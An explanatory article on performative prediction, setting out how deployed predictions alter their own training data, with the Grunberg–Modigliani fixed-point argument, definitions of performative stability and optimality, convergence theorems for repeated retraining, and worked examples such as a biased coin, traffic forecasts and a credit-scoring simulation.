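# Performative prediction and strategic users: how predictions and recommendations change the data they are trained on

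## Predictions that change what they predict: the basic definitions

Performative prediction is prediction in which the deployed model influences the data or the outcomes that it predicts. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about people can change what happens, because it tends to reach those people, or someone with power over them, and they act on it. In machine learning, developers usually fit the next version of a model to data gathered while the previous version was in use, so a model that changes behaviour also changes its successor's training data. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I apologize", which perform an act instead of describing one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits models to examples with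 known outcomes. The paper first appeared in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) dates the field from that year.

Suppose a bank sets interest rates based on each applicant's predicted risk of default. An applicant rated as risky pays a higher rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet and default more likely than it was before the prediction. The prediction is self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the model's risk estimate is then too low, and that the bank could perhaps correct this by making the interest rate one of the model's inputs. Customers who know about the model may also change their payment patterns to suit it. The correlations in the old data then stop holding, which is harder to correct.

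Traffic forecasts usually have the opposite effect. After a concert, a navigation service predicts that a small cross-country road is the quickest way home, and enough drivers follow the advice to block it. The prediction is self-negating, meaning that it makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Some school districts in the United States intend this effect. They predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them, hoping the forecast will turn out wrong.

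Video recommendations, like the loan, can involve a self-fulfilling prediction. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. The platform then records the click as evidence that the prediction was right, although the placement partly caused it. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the founding paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use this example to show how ordinary self-fulfilling predictions have become.

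### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928) that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover look safe again. In a 1935 article, excerpted in MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern*, Morgenstern described "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions" and argued that only an arbitrary decision, and no amount of knowledge, could break it.

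Two papers from 1954 reached the opposite conclusion. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads them as a response to the sociologist Robert Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies, while Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that Herbert Simon, who wrote one of them, said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. Simon studied elections, in which a published poll may draw voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers hear the forecast. They distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change events and still come true.

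The argument is short. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the response function R give the outcome that each forecast produces:

y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes it a fixed point of R. The gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or positive at ŷ = 0, because the outcome cannot fall below 0, and zero or negative at ŷ = 1, because the outcome cannot exceed 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, then by the intermediate value theorem the gap is zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this result from one number to several.

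Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that each point above 50 in a published poll lowers her vote by a quarter of a point, through sympathy for her rival. She will finish on 57.5 per cent if a pollster publishes 60, and on 58 per cent if the pollster publishes 58. Voters react to both polls, but the second is correct because it accounts for their reaction.

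Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that anyone who can forecast correctly in private can, in principle, also do so in public, so the real difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in the 1961 paper that founded the theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match, on average, the predictions of the economist's own model. Modigliani and Simon themselves thought poorly of that theory.

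The proof shows that a correct public forecast exists but gives no way to find it. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster would need to know R, which includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and might never find that out. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that when the economy contains chance, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

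Continuity is also a substantial assumption, and the sociologist Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that human reactions rarely satisfy it. Suppose every driver takes the side road if the published chance of a jam there is below 50 per cent, and none does if it is 50 per cent or higher. Any forecast below 50 per cent then guarantees a jam, and any other forecast guarantees an empty road, so no published forecast can be correct.

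Perdomo avoided this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If the service publishes 49% on a random half of evenings and 50% on the rest, the road jams on half the evenings, and the average forecast is off by only half a percentage point. A test too coarse to separate 49% from 50% will not detect the error. Perdomo's theorem generalises this idea and supplies the method that the 1954 papers lacked. Computer scientists already had algorithms whose forecasts stay accurate on average even when an opponent picks each outcome to make them wrong, and a population that reacts to forecasts cannot cause larger errors than such an opponent. Perdomo showed how to turn any such algorithm into a single randomised predictor, whose error on a chosen set of tests shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. The result holds however sharply R jumps, provided outcomes stay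 within a bounded range and the forecast affects only the outcome, not the features of the person it concerns.

### From one forecast to a model

The older literature concerns one number that everybody reads. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each loan applicant or visitor, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that these individual predictions cause the change, so the aggregate change is the sum of their effects. People can also respond by altering their features, the facts about them that go into the model, whereas Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon let only the outcome change. Finally, a developer chooses from a limited class of models, which may contain no perfect predictor even for a population that never reacts. This matters because a forecast that comes exactly true has no error left to reduce, but a model can still make errors at its fixed point, and a different model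 may do better.

Write x for a person's features, y for the outcome and z = (x, y) for the pair. A vector of parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the model) fixes the prediction f_θ(x). The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on one case; a common choice is squared loss, (y − f_θ(x))². The risk is the average loss over a whole distribution D of cases:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

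Ordinary supervised learning takes D as given and looks for the θ with the lowest risk. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model θ. The map covers changes in both features and outcomes, whatever mechanism causes them. In the basic framework, deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what came before. Later work relaxes this assumption.

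How strongly the data respond is the sensitivity of the map. To define it one needs a distance between distributions, and the usual choice is the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth, and count the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If a new credit model leads a tenth of applicants to cut some debt measure by 2 units and everyone else stays put, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

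W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the parameters. If the bank's parameters had moved by 0.5 in the example, ε would have to be at least 0.4. An ε of zero means that the model has no influence, and ordinary supervised learning returns.

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

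The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Two notions of a good model follow from this. A model θ* is performatively stable if, with the data held at D(θ*), no other model has lower risk:

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ.

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data it induces would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises the performative risk PR(θ), which measures each candidate model's loss on the data that model would induce. An optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's, but in general neither property implies the other.

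Developers can check whether a model is stable by collecting cases under it, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better on those cases. They can't check optimality this way, because they would have to know how every other model performs on the data it would produce, as the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues explains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

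A stable model can be the worst available. Suppose an event is certain to happen if its published probability is above ½, cannot happen if it is below ½, and depends on a fair coin toss if it is exactly ½. A forecast of ½ is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of v happen a fraction v of the time. It is also stable, because no other constant forecast does better on a fair coin. Yet its squared loss is 0.25, and every other forecast has a lower loss. A forecast of 1, for example, always comes true and has zero loss. Perdomo proved more generally that a predictor can pass every calibration test, explain none of the variation in outcomes, and still have a performative risk at least as high as that of any model in the comparison class.

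Game theory has names for the same distinction. A best response is the action that serves an agent best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party commits first, anticipating the best responses of those who follow. A developer who deploys a performatively optimal model acts as the Stackelberg leader, choosing the model with the population's reaction in mind. Performative stability is closer to a Nash equilibrium, since the developer has no reason to switch models when taking the present data as given.

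### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on what the model predicts. A feature X equals either 1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 with probability

½ + μX + εθX

and 0 otherwise. The model predicts f_θ(X) = ½ + θX, so θ expresses how far its forecasts depart from even odds. The constant μ is the coin's natural lean, and ε is the extra lean that comes from the prediction, a self-fulfilling effect. It is also the map's sensitivity in the sense defined above, since changing θ by some amount δ shifts a fraction εδ of the cases from one outcome to the other. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and use squared loss.

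A developer who gathers data before any model is in use finds that Y = 1 in 70 per cent of the cases with X = 1 and in 30 per cent of those with X = −1. The best fit is θ = μ = 0.2. Once deployed, however, this model adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the lean, and the true chance for X = 1 rises to 74 per cent. The developer retrains. The best fit to data produced under a model θ is always μ + εθ, so the parameter goes from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248 and 0.2496, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the limit. The limit solves θ = μ + εθ, which gives

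θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

This is the stable model. Retraining converges in this example because the feedback is weak. Stronger feedback or a less well-behaved loss function can prevent convergence.

To find the optimum, write the performative risk as a function of θ. The squared loss of a probability forecast splits into two parts. If the true chance is q and the forecast is f, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (q − f)². The first term is the coin's own unpredictability, which is greatest at even odds, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Here q = ½ + (μ + εθ)X and f = ½ + θX, and because X² = 1 the result is the same for both values of X:

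PR(θ) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)² = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | True chance for X = 1 | Coin's unpredictability | Penalty for wrong forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback ignored | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
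| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

Unlike the stable model, the optimal model is miscalibrated. It gives people with X = 1 a forecast of 0.833 when their true chance is 0.767, and those with X = −1 a forecast of 0.167 when theirs is 0.233. Compared with the stable model, this exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the loss but also subtracts 0.0086 by moving the true chances further from even, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way steering, in contrast to learning, which fits the population as it is. A developer who judged models only by their loss after deployment would choose the optimal model, even though its forecasts are wrong for everyone.

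The incentive to misreport is not specific to squared loss. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considered an expert paid by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability earns the most on average as long as the forecast does not influence the event. In Chan's "drift" model, announcing p̂ moves the true probability from p to αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where α measures the forecast's influence. Chan proved that announcing p is then no longer the expert's best choice under any strictly proper rule, for every p strictly between 0 and 1 except ½. Under the quadratic rule, the counterpart of squared loss, if misreporting carries no penalty and α is below ½, the best announcement is p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α), capped to stay between 0 and 1. The biased coin fits this model with α = 0.2 and p = 0.75, the stable forecast, so the best announcement overstates p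 at 0.833.

The direction of the error depends on the direction of the feedback. Chan also modelled forecasts that make an event less predictable the more confident they are, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. In the numerical results for three standard scoring rules, experts then understated their confidence. The same happens with the coin if ε is −0.2. The optimal θ falls to 1/7, and the forecast for X = 1 is 0.643, below the true chance of 0.671.

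As a remedy, Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and imposing an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the announcement and p. This requires an auditor who can determine that distance, and Chan leaves open how to impose the penalty on an algorithm.

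## When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues worked out how weak the feedback must be for retraining, which they call repeated risk minimization, to settle as it did with the coin. Let G(θ) stand for the model that fits the data D(θ) best. Each round then replaces the current model θₜ with

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ),

and a performatively stable model is one for which G(θ) = θ. The basic analysis assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution in every round, not just a sample from it, and always finds the exact best fit.

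Retraining does not always approach a stable model as smoothly as in the coin example. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that forecasts travel times on a fixed route. Rain would add w minutes to the trip if nobody saw a forecast, but each minute of forecast delay keeps some drivers away and reduces the actual delay by ε minutes. Suppose w is 12 and ε is 0.5. A model fitted to data from before the forecasts were shown predicts a delay of 12 minutes, which keeps enough drivers away to cut the delay to 12 − 0.5 × 12 = 6 minutes. The retrained model forecasts 6, which brings some of the drivers back and produces a delay of 9. The successive forecasts are 12, 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and they converge to w/(1 + ε) = 8, alternating above and below it by smaller amounts each time.

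If drivers reacted three times as strongly, with ε = 1.5, the forecasts would be 12, −6, 21 and −19.5 minutes, and the swings would keep growing. A stable forecast still exists at 4.8 minutes, but each retraining moves the forecast further from it.

### The convergence theorem

Whether retraining converges depends on ε and on two properties of the loss. The first is γ-strong convexity, which means that the loss, as a function of the parameters, curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖². Its slope then rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so a small change in the data cannot move the best fit far.

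A loss is β-jointly smooth if its gradient (its slope in each parameter) changes by at most β per unit of change in either the parameters or the data point z. This rules out kinks and limits how much a small change in someone's data can affect the model. For the squared loss of a single forecast, (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 per unit of change in either θ or y, so γ and β both equal 2.

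Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss has both properties and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then for any two models θ and θ′

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model, and each round leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the remaining distance. In the coin and traffic examples γ/β is 1, so this fraction is ε. This agrees with the arithmetic, in which each round left a fifth of the distance for the coin's parameter and half for the traffic forecast.

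The proof compares the refits of two deployed models, G(θ) and G(θ′). Let m be the distance between them.

The average loss on the data D(θ) is lowest at G(θ), where its slope is zero. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance from G(θ), so at G(θ′), a distance m away, the slope is at least γm.

On D(θ′), however, the average loss is lowest at G(θ′), so the slope there is zero. Replacing D(θ′) with D(θ) changes the average slope by at most β per unit of earth mover's distance between them, and sensitivity limits that distance to ε‖θ − θ′‖. The slope at G(θ′) on D(θ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.

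Combining the two bounds gives γm ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality. (If a best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but a similar argument works.) The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. A map that shrinks every distance by a constant factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, which for G is the stable model, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point.

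How quickly this happens depends heavily on the factor. Cutting the distance to a thousandth takes 5 rounds if the factor is 0.2, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that convergence is complete only in the limit, and that in practice developers stop once the updates fall below some threshold. That rule can mislead when the factor is close to 1. With a factor of 0.99, the distance to the stable model may still be 99 times the length of the last update.

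A developer can't get under the limit by rescaling the parameters, either. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a rescaling that halves ε also changes γ and β, leaving εβ/γ unchanged.

### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues gave a counterexample for every condition. An example with a single forecast θ between 0 and 1 and squared loss shows why the map needs a finite sensitivity. The outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, as on the side road that jams only when the forecast makes a jam look unlikely. The loss meets the theorem's conditions, but an arbitrarily small step across ½ changes every outcome, so no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity condition. A forecast of 0 produces the outcome 1, the refitted forecast of 1 produces the outcome 0, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists, although θ = ½ is optimal.

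Strong convexity matters even when the feedback is tiny. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y always equal ε times the deployed parameter. If the deployed parameter is positive, so is the outcome, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Once the developer deploys −1, the outcome becomes negative and the loss is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, unless it starts exactly at the stable point, 0. In ordinary supervised learning, training with a loss that is convex but not strongly convex still leads to a best model, only more slowly.

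In the same example, adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² gives the loss curvature, and the best fit after deploying θ becomes −(εβ/γ)θ, as long as that stays within the permitted range. Each round of retraining then flips the sign of θ and multiplies its size by εβ/γ, the theorem's factor. Such penalties, called regularisation, are common in machine learning as a guard against overfitting, and here they can also make retraining converge. They do so by changing the objective, so the resulting model is stable for the penalised loss and may differ from the one that suited the original loss.

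The loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is a large constant, has a kink, so it is not smooth. If the outcome again equals ε times the deployed parameter, retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −1/(2ε).

Finally, the limit on ε itself can't be relaxed. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, the best fit after deploying θ is also 1 + εθ, so each retraining multiplies the distance between any two parameter values by exactly ε. At ε = 1, the parameter rises by 1 each round and there is no stable point. At ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

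These counterexamples make the theorem tight, in that for every way of breaking its conditions, there is some problem on which retraining fails. Retraining may still work on other problems that break them. The earth mover's distance counts all changes in the data, including those that hardly affect the best fit, so a map can have a large ε and still do little to disturb retraining.

### The credit-scoring simulation

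A simulation of loan applicants shows how wide that gap can be. Perdomo and colleagues selected 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, so that about 45 per cent of the borrowers had defaulted. The simulated bank predicted default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

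Applicants could alter three of the features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but faced a penalty for changing these features, equal to the squared size of the change divided by 2ε. The best response was to shift each of the three features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the score. This makes the distribution map ε-sensitive. The shifts did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

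The researchers tried ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. They added a penalty with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below roughly 0.027. Only 0.01 met that condition, but retraining still settled within a few rounds at the small values. It diverged when ε was too large. In a reduced version with two features, the parameters ended close to the performative optimum when ε was small and swung back and forth when it was large.

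Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator with ε = 100 and found the stable model by retraining until the model stopped changing. Retraining therefore probably stops converging somewhere between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, and the theorem's limit was stricter than necessary by a factor of more than a thousand.

The borrowers' records are real, but the researchers wrote the borrowers' reactions into the simulator. Every applicant responds at once, knows the model's weights and shifts their features by the same amount. The experiment is a good check on how conservative the theorem can be. A bank can't use it to learn how large ε is for its own customers, and the theorem is of little practical use to a developer who doesn't know ε.

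### Smaller steps and older data

Refitting the model completely in every round can be expensive, and it commits the developer to the full jump each time. A cheaper procedure, repeated gradient descent, takes one step downhill on the current data and then deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average gradient on D(θₜ)),

where η sets the length of the step. Perdomo and colleagues could prove that this converges only under a stricter condition. Even for very short steps they needed ε below γ/(β + γ), which for squared loss is ½ instead of 1. They left open whether the difference was real. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was not. With a suitable step size, gradient descent converges whenever ε is below γ/β, and at or above that value there are problems on which it fails whatever positive step sizes the developer chooses.

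Such failures include self-fulfilling loops like the outcome 1 + εθ, in which a step of any size leads further from the stable point. Overshooting is easier to fix, by taking smaller steps. When the drivers overreact with ε = 1.5, for example, the service can move its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the delay it observes. After a forecast of 12 and an actual "delay" of −6, it publishes 8.4, then 6.6. The distance to the stable forecast of 4.8 halves each time, whereas full retraining diverged on the same problem.

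Old data can have a similar damping effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, by Khorsandi and colleagues (2024), studies methods that train on datasets from several earlier rounds as well as the latest one. The paper calls them affine risk minimizers and proves that they reach a stable point on a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining does. In the example of the overreacting drivers, if the service fits each forecast to an equal mix of the two latest datasets, the forecasts run 12, 3, 0.75, 9.19, 4.55 and settle slowly at 4.8, because a dataset with an unusually long delay tends to offset one with an unusually short delay. In a self-fulfilling loop with ε above 1, both datasets are off in the same direction, so mixing them only slows the forecasts' movement away from the stable point.

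Khorsandi and colleagues also improved the guarantee for methods that use only the latest dataset, and proved lower bounds on how fast such methods can converge. A lower bound can show whether a slow guaranteed rate is due to the method or to a proof that could be improved. For plain retraining under the original assumptions, the example with outcome 1 + εθ already shows that no proof could guarantee a faster rate, because the distance to the stable point shrinks by exactly the factor in the theorem.

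### When to deploy

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer sees the entire distribution. A developer who has only samples must also decide which updated models to release. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, adjusts the parameters after each new example or small batch, but an update changes the population's future data only if the developer deploys it.

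Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two policies. Under greedy deploy, the developer releases every update, so each example comes from a population reacting to a new model. Under lazy deploy, the developer keeps one model in place while collecting a batch of examples, makes many updates in private and releases only the last. The batches grow over time, and round k uses about k^α examples, where α is a positive number the developer picks. A large batch brings the private updates close to the best fit on the current data, so lazy deploy approximates full retraining. Both policies converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β.

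Greedy deploy converges at the same general rate as stochastic gradient descent on data that the model doesn't affect. After k examples, the expected squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The feedback does slow convergence, because γ − εβ replaces the curvature γ in the usual formula. As ε approaches the limit γ/β, this difference goes to zero and convergence becomes very slow.

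To bring the expected squared distance below some target δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ examples and 1/δ deployments. Lazy deploy needs only about (1/δ)^(1/α) deployments. Since K rounds with growing batches use about K^(α+1) examples in total, its bill for data is roughly (1/δ)^((α+1)/α). For δ = 0.0001, leaving out constants, the counts are:

| Policy | Deployments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
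| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

These are upper bounds, so they don't show which policy is faster on a given problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore compared the two on simulated data, where the model estimated the average of a quantity that rose by ε for each one-unit increase in the published estimate. Greedy deploy did better when ε was small, and lazy deploy did better when ε was close to the limit. Batches that grew slowly made faster progress at the start, but those that grew quickly did better in the long run. In the credit simulator, greedy deploy did better at ε = 0.001. At ε = 100, far outside the guarantee, lazy deploy did clearly better, and it improved further as α rose.

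For most companies, the work and disruption of deploying a new model probably matter as much as the mathematics. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention the engineering work of putting the model into production and the burden on the people who must adapt to it, both of which are reasons to release less often. But a recommender that already updates continuously collects plenty of data under each version, and greedy updates may take little extra effort.

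### How much data retraining needs

The theory for stochastic gradient descent also avoided a serious weakness in the first results on samples. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that full retraining on samples gets within a distance δ of the stable model if ε is below γ/(2β), half the original limit. But the number of examples needed per round grew like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. The credit data have ten features, so if εδ is 0.1, the formula gives roughly a hundred billion applicants per round. The number is so large because the proof requires the sample to resemble the full distribution in every respect, including those that don't matter to the model.

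*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also avoids this growth for retraining, and makes no assumption about the distribution map. It treats retraining as a case of follow-the-leader, a classical algorithm that picks the model with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. When the losses are strongly convex, known results limit how much worse this algorithm can do than the best fixed model in hindsight. The paper uses these results to show that a developer who retrains repeatedly, and then chooses at random among the models produced, ends up close to stable after a reasonable number of examples.

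The side road with its threshold at ½ shows how the randomness helps. Plain retraining alternated between 0 and 1. A developer who starts at 0 and fits each forecast to all outcomes so far gets 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3⁄7 and so on, staying at or just below the threshold. Picking one of the later forecasts at random produces a jam about half the time, and on the resulting data no single forecast does noticeably better than the mixture. The mixture is therefore very nearly stable, although no individual model is. As with Perdomo's randomised forecasts, the drawback is that the developer must accept a model chosen at random. That seems harmless for road traffic, but a bank might find it harder to explain to two identical applicants why they received different scores.

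### Neural networks

Strong convexity excludes most of modern machine learning, because the loss of a neural network has many hills and valleys as a function of its parameters. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how much a network has changed. People react to the network's predictions rather than its parameters, and swapping two of its internal units changes the parameters without changing any prediction.

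Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore moved the whole analysis from parameters to predictions. Squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction even when the prediction comes from a neural network. Their version of sensitivity requires that

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²,

where f and f′ are the prediction functions of two models and the right-hand side averages their squared disagreement over the original population. The χ² divergence on the left measures how much more or less common each kind of case becomes, relative to how common it was. With this definition, retraining converges if

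√(Cε) · M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C is a limit on how much rarer a deployment can make any kind of case. When the prediction is a single probability and the loss is half the squared error, M and γ are both 1, so the condition reduces to Cε < 1.

This result guarantees less than the original theorem in one respect. The predictions settle at a unique limit if the network can represent the average of any two functions it can represent. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, and the guarantee then covers only a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier. This result still assumes that each round finds the best-fitting network, which ordinary training does not ensure.

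The stricter sensitivity condition excludes more cases than it may appear to. The χ² divergence is infinite if a deployment produces cases that were impossible before, however slight the change. In the credit simulation, each applicant's record moves to a new value, so the condition fails for every ε. Simply going back to the earth mover's distance does not solve the problem, because Mofakhami and colleagues showed that their convergence result no longer holds with it.

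Resample-if-Rejected is a different model of how people respond. Someone submits a post to a social network, and a moderation model rejects it with a probability that depends on its score. The person then replaces some easily changed features of the post, which the model treats as a fresh draw from the original population. Deployment makes some kinds of post more common and others rarer, but it never creates a new kind, so the divergence stays finite. In experiments with real data that shifted in this way, neural networks reached stable classifiers. The theorem fits people who try again with something ordinary better than people who invent something the system has never seen, as spammers tend to do.

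### Models trained on their own output

For a generative model, the loop can be more direct, because its text may end up in its successor's training data. A very simple language model might only record how often each word occurs. If a share λ of each new training set is human writing and the rest is the current model's output, then with unlimited data each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from human word frequencies by 1 − λ. Any fixed share of human text above zero therefore makes retraining converge, for the same reason as in the theorem. Without human text the factor is 1, so every model is stable, but nothing corrects the errors that finite samples introduce. A word that makes up a thousandth of the output has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words, and once the model's estimate of its frequency is zero, later generations can't recover it.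 Real language models do more than count words, but a comparable loss can occur in them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites three papers from 2024 on model collapse, in which repeated training on generated text can lose part of the original range or degenerate in other ways. It also connects its own results on retrained language models to the work on performative stability. A language model that has collapsed to a few phrases may be stable, since retraining on those phrases would leave it unchanged.

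## Finding the model that does best after the shift

When retraining converges, it produces a stable model, but other models may have a lower performative risk. To find the best one, a developer needs information that the current data don't contain. The table shows why, using the biased coin with μ = ε = 0.2. Each row gives the risk of every candidate model on the data that one deployed model produces.

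| Deployed model | Risk of θ = 0.2 | Risk of θ = 0.25 | Risk of θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

Deploying one model gives the developer a whole row, because any other model can be scored on the same data. One row is enough to check stability, and 0.25 is stable because no other model does better on the data it produces. But performative risks lie on the diagonal, each in a different row. A developer who has deployed only the stable model sees a risk of 0.1944 for θ = 0.333 and rejects it, although its risk would fall to 0.1833 after deployment. Even a developer who has already deployed the optimal model would see a reason to switch to 0.25, which appears to have a risk of only 0.1792, but that advantage would disappear after the switch.

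### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

If the gap between the two is small, the developer may not need to search. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in a data point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model and every optimal model then lie within a distance of

2·L_z·ε/γ

of each other, where γ is again the curvature of the loss.

To see why, let m be the distance between a stable and an optimal model. By strong convexity, the optimal model's risk on the stable model's data is at least (γ/2)m² higher than the stable model's. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εm, which can lower its risk by at most L_z·ε·m. Once deployed, the optimal model must do at least as well as the stable one, so L_z·ε·m ≥ (γ/2)m², and dividing by m gives the bound. The stable model's excess risk is at most L_z·ε·m − (γ/2)m², which is no more than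 (L_z·ε)²/(2γ) for any m.

For the coin, where θ can range from −½ to ½, L_z is 1 and γ is 2. The bound is therefore 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. But L_z often grows with the range of parameters the developer allows, and the bound can then be larger than the width of that range.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, gave an example in which this happens and the stable model is the worst one available. The outcome z always equals εθ, and the loss is

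−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Each retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so retraining converges to the stable model at 0 if ε is below γ/β. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative and the risk is highest at 0. For any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest performative risk. If the developer allows parameters up to a distance R from 0, the bound on the distance from the stable model is more than R, so every permitted model satisfies it. The stable model's excess risk grows with R², without limit.

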